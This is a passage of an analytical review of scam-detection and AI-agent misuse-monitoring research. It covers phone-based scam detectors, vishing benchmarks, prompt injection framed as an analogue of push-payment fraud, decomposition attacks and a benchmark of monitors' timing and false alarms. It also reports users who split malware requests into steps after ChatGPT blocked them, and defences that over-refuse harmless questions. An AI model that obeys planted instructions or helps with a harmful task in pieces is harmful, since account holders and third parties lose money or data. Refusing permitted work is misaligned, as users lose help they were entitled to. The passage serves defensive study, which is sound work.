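A false alert rate of 14.8% per window is high. A trajectory of 96 events has about 18 windows, so a user who never met a scammer and had only six or seven app events a day would get a false alert every five or six days. Someone who used their phone more would get more false alerts. Gao and colleagues did not test such users directly, because every trajectory in their data contains a scam.

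Their other experiments support looking at sequences. A simple classifier that read one event description at a time was right 55.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With neither the memory nor the list of patterns, the hit rate was only 48.6% and the false alert rate rose to 22.5%. Shuffling the scam events reduced consistency from 76.5% to 61.8%, but the hit rate fell only to 57.6%, so most of the evidence came from which events occurred together.

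ORACLE did worse on unfamiliar scams. On three types left out of its training data, its hit rate was 48.7% and its false alert rate was 22.4%. Adding examples of these types to its memory and list of patterns, without retraining the model, improved the rates to 56.4% and 18.1%.

### Victims' stories in other people's phones

Complete records of victims' phones are hard to get, so Gao and colleagues constructed them. They used a language model to turn victims' reports to Chinese police into sequences of app events, then inserted these events, in their original order, into app records from unrelated people.

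This could make detection look easier than it is. Victims report a scam after discovering it, so they tend to describe the details that now seem important. A report may mention a link from an unknown recruiter, even though the victim thought at the time that she was hearing from a real employer. The harmless events also came from different sources, and a model could learn to recognise the source instead of the scam. To prevent this, the team had the same language model rewrite the text from each source in the same format. The classifier's score of 55.1% suggests that single descriptions revealed little, though a language model might detect differences that a simple classifier can't.

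Splicing may also make the memory organised by person look more reliable than it would be in practice. The phone's owner never knew the scammer, so the scammer's name appears only in scam events. A real victim might have added him to a group chat with her friends, or paid a new builder in the same week. Gao and colleagues found that retrieval became less reliable when one name appeared in many unrelated events.

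Real victims also react to a scam as it unfolds, for example by looking up the investment company, asking a sister for advice or deleting messages. The spliced records include such reactions only if the victim reported them, and it's hard to say whether including more would help or hinder a detector. The comparisons between versions of ORACLE are therefore more trustworthy than the rates themselves, because every version was tested on the same artificial records.

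### Predicting when the demand will come

Even after a detector has recognised a scam, it helps to know how soon the scammer will ask for money. In *PreScam* (2026), Sun, Ma and colleagues studied this using 11,573 conversations that language models had extracted from reports to the Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker website. They divided each conversation into initial contact, engagement and termination, when the scammer tries to get money or information. After each round of engagement, a model had to estimate whether the scammer's next move would begin termination.

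The best model was BERT, a small language model trained on 80% of the conversations. Its AUC, here the chance that it scored a round just before the final stage higher than an earlier round, was 83.4%. A model given only the round number reached 77.6%. Four general-purpose language models with no special training did worse still, with AUCs from 63.3% to 69.9%.

That comparison is a little unfair to the general-purpose models. Most victims' accounts have only three to five rounds, even if the scam lasted for months, so the round number is a strong clue to how close the account is to its end. Only the trained models could learn this from the data.

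Sun and colleagues also set each model's threshold to give a 10% false alarm rate and measured how early the first alert came. Grok 4.1 Fast, which had the lowest AUC, gave the longest warning, 2.03 rounds before the final stage, compared with 1.50 for BERT. A model can get a long average warning by raising alerts at the wrong time, so this measure means little without the AUC. Every conversation was a scam, so a "false alarm" here is an alert that came too early in a real scam. The test did not measure how often the models would flag an ordinary chat with a recruiter.

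In a second task, language models had to predict what the scammer would do in the rest of the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 79% of the scammer's actions when it could list as many as it liked, but only 64% when it had to give the exact number, so some of its success came from making extra guesses.

*Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) examines single voice-phishing ("vishing") calls. Two language models labelled each of the callers' 35,340 turns in 5,645 synthetic Chinese scam calls with a tactic, such as building trust, applying pressure, gathering information or asking for money. About 86% of the calls reached information gathering, which includes getting the victim to install a malicious app, but only 6.4% reached a demand for money.

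At each turn, a model predicted whether the caller would ask for information or money within the next few turns. The table shows how often one type of model raised an alarm at least one turn before the first demand for money. The threshold allowed false alarms in at most 10% of the calls that never reached such a demand.

| What the model received | Calls that asked for information first (40) | Calls that asked only for money (27) |
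|---|---|---|
| Tactic labels | 2.5% | 33.3% |
| Words | 70.0% | 81.5% |
| Words and tactic labels | 75.0% | 88.9% |

Adding the labels to the words improved the result by only two calls in each column, so the evidence that they help is weak. But they made a difference in one call, where a "customer service agent" offered a shopping coupon. When the caller asked the victim to download an app, the model with both inputs put the chance of a demand for money at 99%, compared with 2% for the model with only the words. The demand came two turns later.

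Some demands come with no build-up. In one of the synthetic calls, the caller opens by telling a parent that a gang abroad is holding their son and that they must wire a ransom of 1,000,000 yuan immediately. In the next turn, he adds that the gang may hurt the son. The caller had already made his demand by this point, when the model with both inputs estimated the chance of a demand at 4% and the model with only the words estimated it at 66%.

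The labels for this call are also doubtful. They classify the opening turn as trust building, although it mentions the ransom, and the second turn as the first demand for money. If other calls are mislabelled in the same way, some of the "early" alarms in the table came after the caller had asked for money.

The fake kidnapping is closer to coercion in the strict sense than most scams. Unlike a partner's long-term control, it leaves a detector almost no time to recognise it, because the scammer makes the threat and the demand in the same sentence.

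### Judging a call while it is going on

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, gave five language models Chinese call transcripts one turn at a time to measure how much accuracy the models lose when they judge a call early. Nobody received a warning in the experiment, despite the title, and the team left a user study for later.

The models caught at least 98% of the scams. But on synthetic calls, four of the five had a precision of only 70% to 77%, down from at least 95% when they read the whole call before deciding. About half of these calls were scams, so the four models must have flagged roughly 30% to 40% of the harmless ones. The makers of the harmless calls had deliberately made them difficult by building them around suspicious words. In one, an airline agent helping a customer change a flight set off the alarm by mentioning a payment.

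Shen and colleagues then allowed the same four models to answer "uncertain". This raised their precision to between 77% and 85% but lowered their detection rates to between 90% and 98%. It also delayed some alarms. In a call from a fake police officer, the alarm came at the tenth turn instead of the sixth. He asked for the victim's identity card details in that turn, so a victim who answered promptly would have had almost no time to react.

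*Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (Vo, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that analyses the sound of a call directly instead of its transcript. On synthetic English calls, it had an AUC of 95.3% after 10 seconds and 99.6% after a minute. These figures are probably too high, because a model given only each call's length had an AUC of 86% on the same calls. The synthetic scams therefore differed from the synthetic harmless calls in ways that have little to do with fraud. On a larger set of Mandarin calls, the system was right only 71% of the time.

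*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) reports an experiment that tested warnings on 90 people aged 20 to 59. They were divided into three groups and went through a simulated scam call. One group saw a visual alert when the caller asked for financial information. Another saw a prediction of the scammer's next sentence, with a warning, the Korean police logo and an alert tone. The researchers used only predictions they judged accurate, so the experiment cannot show how people would respond to a system that is sometimes wrong.

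A bank usually can't listen to the scammer's call, but it can hold a payment and ask the customer about it. Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, built a system to help staff identify the kind of scam from the customer's answers. The team sorted Scam Tracker reports into 18 scenarios, such as fake job offers and government impersonation, and grouped these into six broader types. They then trained the system on these reports and on conversations between customers and bank staff.

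The system identified the broad type of scam correctly 84% of the time and the exact scenario about 75% of the time. After the customer's first useful answer, it identified the scenario correctly in only 56% to 58% of cases, but one more answer added 11 to 16 percentage points. Accuracy then rose slowly to about 79%. Two relevant answers may therefore be enough for staff to stop asking general questions and explain how that scam works.

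The 1,115 test conversations are synthetic and modelled on real fraud investigations, although the abstract describes them as real. They came from Charm Security, which employs some of the paper's authors. The customers in the published example answer frankly, but a victim whom the caller has told to lie would give the system much less useful information. Lee and colleagues list isolating the victim from family, bank or police as a separate tactic.

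### What privacy costs in accuracy

To catch the investment scam in the first table, software would have to follow the man's chats, apps and payments for two weeks. It would have to do the same for everyone else, including people who never meet a scammer, and would process the words of friends and relatives who had not agreed to it. Gao and colleagues concede that even summaries of app use can expose sensitive habits, and that others could use such a system for surveillance or profiling.

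One way to address this is to store less, as ORACLE does by keeping app types and short summaries instead of full messages. But a model still has to read the screen to write the summaries, and a description such as "joined a part-time job group" is fairly revealing. Gao and colleagues did not run the same streaming test with full messages, so the loss in accuracy is unknown.

Lee and colleagues go further and suggest that a phone could label each turn of a call with a tactic and send only the labels to an outside service. In their results for calls that asked for information first, the model that used only labels gave early warning of 2.5% of the demands for money, compared with 70% for the model that used only words. Labels were much better at predicting requests for information. This design might therefore suit warnings about passwords or suspicious apps, but it would be a poor way to stop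 payments.

Another option is to remove personal details before a language model reads the call. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) proposes a tool that lets users choose how much to remove, since people differ in what they consider private. However, a request for a card number or an identity document is often the best evidence of a scam, so a tool that deletes the number must leave enough for the model to recognise that the caller asked for it.

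Processing everything on the phone would keep the data away from companies, but phones can only run fairly small models. When Gao and colleagues reduced ORACLE's main model from 4 billion parameters to 0.6 billion, the hit rate fell from 63.8% to 57.8% and the false alert rate rose from 14.8% to 26.7%. Vo and colleagues' system is smaller still, at 95 million parameters, and processes speech much faster than people talk, but they timed it on servers, not phones.

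Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2025), in *AI-in-the-Loop*, use federated learning, in which each device trains on its own data and shares only changes to the model. They add differential privacy, which uses random noise to hide any one person's contribution. They report that this did not reduce performance, but the two measures they cite, novelty and safety, are not detection rates. Their system also talks to scammers to keep them occupied. They found that loosening the restrictions on these conversations improved detection but increased the risk of revealing personal information.

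None of these methods protects a user from someone who has access to the phone. A husband who knows his wife's passcode could open a memory like ORACLE's and find a summary of her recent contacts, organised by person.

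## Agent sessions: what carries over from fraud detection

ORACLE had to infer scams from app events because a phone records what its owner does but seldom why. An AI agent's session is much easier to interpret because it contains the user's instructions, the agent's description of each step, and every tool call (a request to a program such as email, a browser or a payment service) and its result.

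Suppose the woman in the "safe account" example has an agent that can use her bank account. The agent now raises the limit and types in the payee for her. The table shows several ways the agent could end up serving a harmful purpose.

| Case | Who gives the instruction | Whose purpose it serves | Does the account holder know? | Closest kind of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief logs in as her and tells the agent to pay him | The thief | The thief's | No | Account takeover |
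| An emailed invoice contains hidden text that tells the agent to pay | The sender of the invoice | The sender's | No | APP fraud, with the agent in the victim's place |
| A caller frightens her into telling the agent to pay | The account holder | The caller's | She knows about the payment but not its real purpose | APP fraud at one remove |
| Her partner threatens her until she tells the agent to pay | The account holder | The partner's | Yes | Payment under threat |
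| She runs a scam herself and gets the agent's help one small step at a time | The account holder | Her own | Yes | Wrongdoing by the customer |

Stealing control of someone's agent is ordinary account takeover, and it already happens. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys, the long passwords that let programs use an AI service. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain. Attackers also stayed in many of the hijacked office accounts for a week or more. But a bank thief usually wants the owner's money, and the owner is likely to notice the loss. The criminals with the API key wanted to use the model, so much of the harm fell on strangers, and the key's owner might have noticed only a larger bill.

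Prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in something it reads, has the same structure as authorised push payment (APP) fraud. A legitimate actor with valid access serves an outsider's purpose, so checking the login and device doesn't detect it. The two differ more when somebody checks with the account holder. The victim of an investment scam will often confirm the payment because he believes the investment is real, but a user whose agent obeyed a hidden instruction never wanted the payment and can say so. A monitor (a separate system that reads the session and flags suspected harm) can also read the deceptive text itself, such as an invoice containing a hidden instruction, whereas a bank rarely hears the criminal's phone call.

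A scammed user who instructs an agent is harder to protect. The agent does what she asked, so a monitor that compares its actions with her instructions will find nothing wrong. A user whose partner has threatened her might also make a plain request to send him money. The tests described below don't cover either situation, because in all of them the harm comes from a malicious user or from text that an outsider planted.

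In decomposition, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. She is hiding her own purpose, and nobody has deceived or forced her. The victims are usually outside the session. The closest equivalent in banking is a money mule who knows what he is doing. If asked to explain herself, such a user will probably lie, so the evidence has to come from what the requests would accomplish together.

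### What the record loses and gains

Most signs of coaching disappear when an agent fills in the form. Nobody types the account number in short bursts or hesitates before pressing "submit", and the pace of the session depends on the software. The user still has to write an instruction, but one sentence provides very little data for a model of her typing, and she can paste it. Her phone could still detect an active call or a shared screen while she writes.

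The monitor does, however, have her words and the exact details of each tool call, such as the recipient, the amount or the name of an attached file. Where a bank's record might show a large payment to a new account, the agent's record might also show that she asked it to "move everything before the hackers get it".

People who misuse AI can be open about their aims in writing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to produce social media content and automate logins. Their operators also asked it to write and polish their work reports, which set out their aim of building credible, lasting accounts and what they understood about the platforms' detection systems. But what users write can also be misleading. A caller can dictate the victim's instruction to the agent, and a malicious user can invent an innocent reason for a request.

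An agent can also ask what a payment is for before making it. Some people already consult a chatbot when they suspect a scam. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. That estimate relies on the company's internal data, and the people checking for scams were already suspicious enough to ask, unlike the woman on the "safe account" call.

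### Reading all the requests together

In 2025 Chen and colleagues proposed a simple defence against decomposition. Their monitor reads all the user's requests so far, estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal, and stops the session if that probability crosses a threshold. They tested the monitor with ten language models on DecomposedHarm, their own collection of harmful tasks split into innocuous steps. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reports that a small model did better than reasoning models, at a fraction of the cost, if its prompt included worked examples or told it to reason step by step.

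Chen and colleagues counted an alarm as successful if it came no later than the request that made the harmful goal achievable. An alarm at the first request therefore counted as successful, even if nothing in that request justified it.

The new benchmark, which a team at the University of Oxford published in October 2026, uses a stricter test and adds prompt injection. It has about 6,200 synthetic sessions, or "traces":

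- **Decomposition.** The team took 582 harmful tasks from DecomposedHarm, each split into between three and 13 requests, and 583 harmless tasks with several steps.
- **Decomposition with padding.** These are the same 582 harmful tasks with harmless requests inserted at random.
- **Refusals.** These 1,644 copies of harmful sessions end with the agent refusing to continue.
- **Prompt injection.** In each of these 2,828 sessions, the agent reads a planted instruction that claims to come from the user. It obeys in 1,881 of them and ignores the instruction in the other 947.

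One language model, Google's Gemma 4, wrote the agent's messages and made up the tool results, except for the opening of each injection session, which came from recorded tests of other agents.

The team measured timing with a "harm window". It opens when the agent first commits to a concretely harmful action, and closes when the agent makes the tool call that carries out the final goal. In one session with 72 messages, numbered from 0, a user wants to steal a company's financial data:

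1. At message 14, the agent drafts an email asking employees for their passwords. The window is still closed, because a draft harms nobody.
2. At message 25, it says it will send the email, which opens the window.
3. It collects the replies and, at message 51, logs in as an employee.
4. At message 68, it emails the stolen data to the attacker's address, which closes the window.

A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between messages 25 and 68, which is an unusually long window. The median window is ten messages for decomposition and two for injection, where the agent announces an action in one message and takes it in the next. Stopping an injected payment therefore usually means acting between those two messages.

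### Judging the action or the content

The team tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were prompts for a general-purpose language model, and three used ready-made safety classifiers. The table gives results for five of the prompts, with Gemma 4 as the monitor.

AUC again measures how reliably a monitor scores harmful sessions above harmless ones, and guessing would give 50%. For the other columns, the team chose thresholds that flagged no more than 10% of harmless sessions. It chose them separately for each column, so a monitor might not achieve its best detection rate and its best timing at the same threshold.

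| What the monitor judges | Decomposition: AUC | Decomposition: harmful sessions flagged | Decomposition: first flag in window | Injection: AUC | Injection: first flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 90.4% | 78.4% | 33.4% | 92.1% | 62.4% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 95.2% | 94.3% | 43.3% | 98.5% | 94.9% |
| The agent's conduct, from quotes that a first model call picks out | 95.3% | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.0% | 90.0% |
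| The overall intent of the conversation | 96.0% | 95.6% | 16.6% | 52.1% | No usable threshold |
| The user's requests and the tool results (Chen and colleagues' basic prompt) | 94.5% | 94.4% | 13.6% | 51.1% | No usable threshold |

The monitors that judged the content of the conversation did very well on decomposition but were close to chance on injection. Every injection session contains the planted instruction, even when the agent ignores it, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction itself will give a high score whether or not the agent follows it. The monitor that judged overall intent gave the maximum score to 63% of the harmless injection sessions.

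The detector may still have detected attempts to hijack the agent but been unable to distinguish those that worked from those that failed. A bank with a similar detector would flag every customer who received a scam call, including those who hung up. Those flags might be useful for warning people about a new scam, but they would be a poor reason to block the customers' payments.

The question in the prompt made a large difference. The team changed Chen and colleagues' basic prompt so that the monitor also saw the agent's messages and judged its latest action. The AUC on injection rose from 51.1% to 85.2% with Gemma 4, and from 61.7% to 98.7% with Qwen3.6.

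The safety classifiers, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, had AUCs of 90% to 93% on decomposition but only 80% and 63% on injection. They detect categories of harmful content, none of which covers an agent that obeys an instruction its user never gave.

The results support reading the whole conversation, but less strongly than the idea of decomposition might suggest. Nine models ran both monitors on decomposition, and with all nine, judging overall intent gave a higher AUC than reading a single message. The difference was only 3 to 9 percentage points, because the single-message monitor already did well. Each request may look harmless, but the agent's response often doesn't. For example, logging in with an employee's stolen password is suspicious whatever came before it. Padding the sessions with harmless requests hardly helped the attacker. With Gemma 4, it changed AUCs by at most 1.2 points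 and lowered detection rates by 1 to 5 points.

### Alarms before the harm

On decomposition, the monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first flag inside the window in only 33–50% of harmful sessions. This range is optimistic because the team chose the thresholds using the same harmless sessions it used to measure false alarms. When it set the thresholds in advance on separate sessions, the range with Gemma 4 fell to 21–38%.

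Larger models didn't solve the problem. The team tested ten models as the monitor that sees the whole conversation and judges the latest action. Across the ten, the first flag fell inside the window in 43% to 56% of the harmful sessions without padding. The figure for the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, was 47%. On injection, by contrast, the share rose from 26% with this model to 94% with a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family.

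Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. With the thresholds fixed in advance, at most 3% of harmful sessions were first flagged too late. The team examined 21 of the early flags. Preparation, such as drafting a phishing email or looking up a target, triggered 18 of them. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and one had no basis.

A bank would want most of these early flags. ORACLE's earliness measure gave higher scores to alarms that came soon after a scam began, whereas the harm window doesn't count them. The team excludes them because a monitor that reacts too soon would keep interrupting the agent's work. But interrupting a harmful session does little damage, and the 10% limit already accounts for interruptions to harmless ones. The 33% to 50% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much harm a monitor would prevent.

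The window is more useful for identifying alarms that were correct only by chance. With three of Chen and colleagues' prompts, Qwen3.6 flagged between 17% and 25% of the harmful injection sessions. Most of those flags came before the agent had read the planted instruction, so they can't have been reactions to the attack, though a detection rate alone would have counted them as successes.

Refusals show whether a monitor can detect that the danger has passed. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitor that rated overall intent still flagged 82% to 99% of sessions with nine of the ten models. It usually scored the refusal above 8 out of 10, apparently treating a message that declined to help with suspected fraud as more evidence of fraud. The monitors that rated actions hardly ever flagged the refusal, but with most models they had already flagged 28% to 48% of these sessions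 because of earlier messages. Some of those users were planning something harmful, so a company might still want to know about them, but each flag takes up a reviewer's time after the agent has already stopped.

### A false alarm rate of 10%

A limit of 10% is very loose by banking standards. The bank in the earlier example had 50 scams among a million sessions a day, so this limit would allow about 100,000 false alarms a day. Even a monitor that caught 94% of the scams would raise about 2,100 false alarms for each scam it caught. At the average loss per case, the bank would break even only if each false alarm cost it no more than about £1.10.

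The fraud systems described earlier raise fewer false alarms than the agent monitors, but they also catch less. JD.com's CLUE flagged about 0.06% of legitimate sessions while catching 30% of the fraud. HERMES flagged 5.4% of all sessions to catch half of the fraud. That rate is closer to the agent monitors' and is practical only if each flag triggers a light, automatic check.

Harmful sessions might be more common among agents than scams are at a bank. If one session in 100 were harmful, the same monitor would raise about ten false alarms for each real one. A company could probably handle that with a second stage of review. The benchmark can't show how common harmful sessions are, because the team decided how many to include.

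Making these monitors stricter is difficult. If at most 2% of harmless sessions may be flagged, five of the six results for the three main Gemma 4 monitors (each tested on decomposition and injection) have no usable threshold. Suspicion scores stop at 10, so if more than 2% of harmless sessions get a 10, even the highest threshold flags too many of them. A bank would need scores that still distinguish between the most suspicious sessions.

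Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a more encouraging result. At the highest threshold, it flagged 55% of harmful decompositions and none of the harmless sessions. But this test used only a quarter of the data, including roughly 130 harmless sessions. A monitor with a 2% false alarm rate would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none of them.

### Weighing an innocent reading against a harmful one

A model that has to give a single suspicion score may settle on refusal as soon as it sees a sensitive topic, or on compliance because a request sounds polite. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a chatbot to consider both possibilities before every answer. Their method is for jailbreaks, in which a user coaxes a chatbot into producing harmful material, and it changes the chatbot itself instead of adding a separate monitor. At each turn, the chatbot does the following:

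1. It looks for 11 signs of manipulation in the conversation so far, such as a claim of authority, gradual escalation or a task split into pieces.
2. It makes the best case that the user has a legitimate purpose and rates its plausibility from 1 to 10.
3. It does the same for a harmful purpose.
4. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. It then answers normally at 1 or 2, answers cautiously at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

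The team tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against seven kinds of attack that unfold over several turns. On average, the attacks succeeded against the original model for 74.9% of harmful goals. The average fell to 14.5% after the training, compared with 31.4% for the best of six other defences. Two kinds of attack absent from the training data succeeded against the trained model for 20.0% and 19.2% of goals.

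The trained model also fully answered 93.3% of harmless questions that sounded sensitive, about the same as the original model. The defence that came second against attacks fully answered only 53.1%. Each question was a single prompt, so the result doesn't show how often the model would refuse partway through a long but innocent conversation about a sensitive subject.

The model found at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of attacks at the first turn and in 85% by the seventh, while the share stayed near zero in harmless conversations. Part of the increase may be a selection effect. Some attacks end as soon as they succeed, so the conversations that last seven turns are more likely to be those where the model had already found signs of manipulation.

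A likelihood ratio also compares two explanations, but TRACE's ratings aren't probabilities and don't account for how rare attacks are. Miah and colleagues show that the model's decisions follow both ratings, but it is hard to say how much the two readings contributed because TRACE also differs from the other defences in its training data.

To apply to a scammed user, the method would need to include a third explanation for her request. A request to move all her savings to a new account could come from an honest user acting for herself, from a thief, or from an honest user whom somebody else is directing. If the model only classifies the user's own purpose as good or bad, it will correctly classify hers as good and then help her lose the money.

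### Deciding which step is harmful

Timing results depend on where someone decides the harm begins. In the "safe account" session, the woman raises her limit five minutes before the payment. The payment is clearly harmful, but raising the limit could count as part of the scam or as an ordinary change of settings.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Agent MechSuits* with agents that control a computer by typing commands. An agent might create an empty script, which is harmless, and later fill it with malicious code. Labelling every step of a malicious task as harmful trains a detector to recognise the task's purpose but gives it little guidance about when to step in, while labelling preparatory steps as harmless understates the danger. They decided to label a step as harmful only if it directly carried out an attack.

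They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the agent's internal calculations instead of its words. It classified between 95% and 99% of steps correctly, depending on the model. But the training and test data included only the clearest steps from malicious tasks, those in which the agent carried out an attack or refused to. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the probe would classify the ambiguous preparatory steps that make labelling hard.

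In a second test, the probe correctly flagged the step just before an attack in 12 of 13 cases (92%) with one model and 30 of 31 (97%) with another. Every example was a step before an attack, so a probe that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Luo and colleagues treat the result as preliminary. The probe didn't reliably trigger on prompt injection, much like the monitors that did well on decomposition but failed on injection.

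The labels in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* come mostly from language models. Claude Opus 5 marked the first concretely harmful action in each harmful decomposition, without seeing the user's stated goal. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, repeated the task for 40 sessions and chose exactly the same message in 27. They disagreed mainly about whether an action was harmful at all.

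In 105 of the 1,164 harmful decompositions, Claude Opus 5 found no concretely harmful action. The detection and timing results exclude these sessions because they have no harm window. A harmful task with no harmful step is the clearest case of decomposition, so the published detection rates omit some of the cases where a trajectory would matter most.

### Evidence from several accounts

AI companies often investigate whole accounts or groups of accounts rather than single sessions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its staff summarised what each account had done and identified 13,873 actions, or about 17 per account.

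Some of the evidence comes from outside the AI service. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information as sources of leads. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), investigators linked accounts used to develop malware to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for such groups. A monitor that could read only the ChatGPT sessions would have missed this link.

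The company reports also show that decomposition happens outside laboratories. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, OpenAI found Russian-speaking users who asked for coding help step by step after ChatGPT blocked their direct requests for malware. The blocked requests would be useful evidence, but a monitor would have to keep records across sessions to use them when a user makes the direct request in one session and the harmless-looking ones in the next.

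Scams may involve several accounts at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to target young men in Indonesia. Its members wrote some prompts by hand and ran an automated chatbot. In an earlier case, OpenAI banned a scam network's accounts together, shared identifying details with other companies and the authorities, and tried to make it harder for the scammers to return. Banks look for links between accounts for a similar reason, as Capital One does with ATLAS.

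These reports don't show how well the companies detect misuse, because they describe cases the companies caught and the number missed is unknown. Anthropic also says it chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and novel rather than typical.

Even a company that links all its own accounts may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform" and sometimes involves several AI models. According to OpenAI, one influence operation, probably Russian, returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed meant for other models. Each company would have a record of only its own part, as with the investment scam that moved from one app to another.

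## New users and new agents: judging behaviour without a history

A company that sees only part of an operation may also have seen it for only a few days. Many of the detectors described so far compare a user with the same user's past, which doesn't work if there is too little past to compare with. Engineers call this a cold start. It can arise in three situations:

| Situation | Example | What the bank lacks |
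|---|---|---|
| A new account | A student opens her first account | Any record of this customer |
| A first time for an old account | A customer of 20 years pays a house deposit | A record of this customer doing this |
| A first time for everyone | The bank adds a button for splitting bills | A record of anyone doing this |

A new account builds up a history within a few months, but a customer may pay a house deposit only once in their life, so the bank may have no earlier one to compare it with.

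Sometimes a history exists but the detector cannot access it. Of the 989 hijacked office accounts that Shah and colleagues studied, 276 (28%) had no earlier logins on record, so the team could not apply its rule for telling owners from attackers. The employees may have used these accounts for years, but their employers had only recently become customers of Barracuda, the security company that supplied the data, and the team had no logins from before then.

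### Borrowing from other customers

A bank with little data on one customer can start from what customers in general do, then give her own record more weight as it grows. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls an estimate based on little data towards an average. DuMouchel, whose test of command transitions was one of the six methods in the masquerader experiment, used this formula for the probability that a user goes from action j to action k:

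p = (n_jk + v × q_k) / (n_j + v)

- **n_jk** is the number of times this user has gone straight from j to k.
- **n_j** is the number of times this user has done j and then anything else.
- **q_k** is how often the user does k overall, whatever came before. It is itself an average of the user's own rate and the population's.
- **v** is the weight of q_k, expressed as a number of imaginary past observations.

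For someone with no history, n_jk and n_j are both zero, v cancels out, and p equals the population's rate.

Suppose a customer has never added a payee straight after logging in, q is 2% and v is 20. With only four logins on record, p is 0.4 / 24, or about 1.7%. With 400, it is 0.4 / 420, or about 0.1%. The same act is therefore about 17 times less likely from the long-standing customer.

If 20% of thieves add a payee straight after logging in, the likelihood ratio is 12 for the newer customer and 210 for the longer-standing one. With one takeover in 20,000 sessions, the odds of a takeover rise to about 1 to 1,700 for the newer customer and 1 to 95 for the longer-standing one. The longer history makes the evidence much stronger, but nearly all the flagged customers would still be honest people doing something for the first time.

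The result depends heavily on v, which DuMouchel estimated from the data and kept between 0.5 and 5,000. v is high when a user's next action hardly depends on the previous one. With a v of 0.5, four logins would lower p to 0.2%, while with a v of 5,000, p would still be 1.9% after 400 logins. The example also keeps q fixed. In the full method, q also falls if the user never does k, so a long-standing customer adding her first payee would look even stranger.

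To allow for changing habits, DuMouchel halved the weight of old observations each time a set number of new ones arrived. If a bank used a half-life of 200 logins, a customer's record would never count for more than about 290 logins, and p in the example could not fall below about 0.13%.

The formula is little help when a behaviour is new to everyone. When the bank launches its bill-splitting button, the population's rate of use is close to zero, so every customer who tries it looks suspicious. Within a day or two the bank will have thousands of examples, but these only show that the behaviour is common. If criminals are the first to find a use for the button, much of the early data will come from them.

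### Peer groups, pretrained models and early limits

A bank's whole customer population is a crude standard for judging a student or a building firm. In 2001 the statisticians Richard Bolton and David Hand proposed peer group analysis, which finds the accounts that have behaved most like a given account and then checks whether that account drifts away from them. If most builders spend more in spring, one builder's higher spending is unremarkable. But a new account has no past behaviour to match, so the bank has to choose peers using what it knows when the account opens, such as the customer's age, region or occupation.

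The bank then assumes that people who share these characteristics use their accounts in similar ways, which is a poor assumption for a 19-year-old who runs a business. *PANTHER*, the WeChat Pay system that predicts a user's next payment, learns to treat users as similar if they live in the same region and are within two years of each other in age. Adding this step raised the share of correct first guesses from 23.5% to 24.5%, so age and region added little to what the model had already learned from users' profiles and payments.

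Comparing a customer with similar customers can sometimes reveal coercion that the customer's own history does not show. If a man has controlled his wife's money since she opened her account, the comparison might show that she keeps unusually little of her wages. However, a woman who willingly pools her money with her husband's would look the same.

A pretrained model learns general patterns from many users, then applies them to new ones without needing a predefined group. For users left out of its training data, *PANTHER* predicted the next payment correctly 23.3% of the time, almost as often as for other users. A version without the pretraining was correct 5.8% of the time. These users were new to the model but not necessarily to WeChat Pay, and the paper doesn't report how many payments they had already made, so the result is weak evidence about someone making a first or second payment.

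A bank can also limit the damage while it builds up a new customer's history, for example by capping transfers at £500 a day in the first month and £5,000 afterwards. This works even if the bank can't tell which new customers are criminals. But the cap inconveniences an honest customer who switches banks just before buying a house, and a criminal can get past the lower limit by opening 20 accounts, making small, ordinary payments for a month, and then moving £100,000 a day.

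A criminal who ages an account can also shape its baseline. If he adds a payee straight after 10 of his first 40 logins, the formula gives that act a probability of 17%, so it no longer looks odd. But waiting slows him down and gives the bank a month to notice that the 20 accounts share a laptop.

### Honest people with unusual habits

All these methods except the limits treat rare behaviour as more suspicious, so they flag honest people with unusual habits more often. In the masquerader experiment's uniqueness method, the first time a user types a command, it adds to their suspicion score in proportion to the share of users who have never used it. With 50 users, a command that 40 of them have used adds 0.2 points and one that none of them has used adds 1, so a newcomer's unusual tool can add five times as much to their score as a common one.

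Unusual behaviour was also widespread in that experiment. Almost half of the commands were used by only one person, but they made up 3% of everything people typed. Many users therefore seem to have behaved much like everyone else most of the time and occasionally done something nobody else did. Schonlau and colleagues observe that unusual behaviour is generally easier to spot when the members of a community are alike. A large bank's customers are not alike, so unusual behaviour among them is probably harder to spot.

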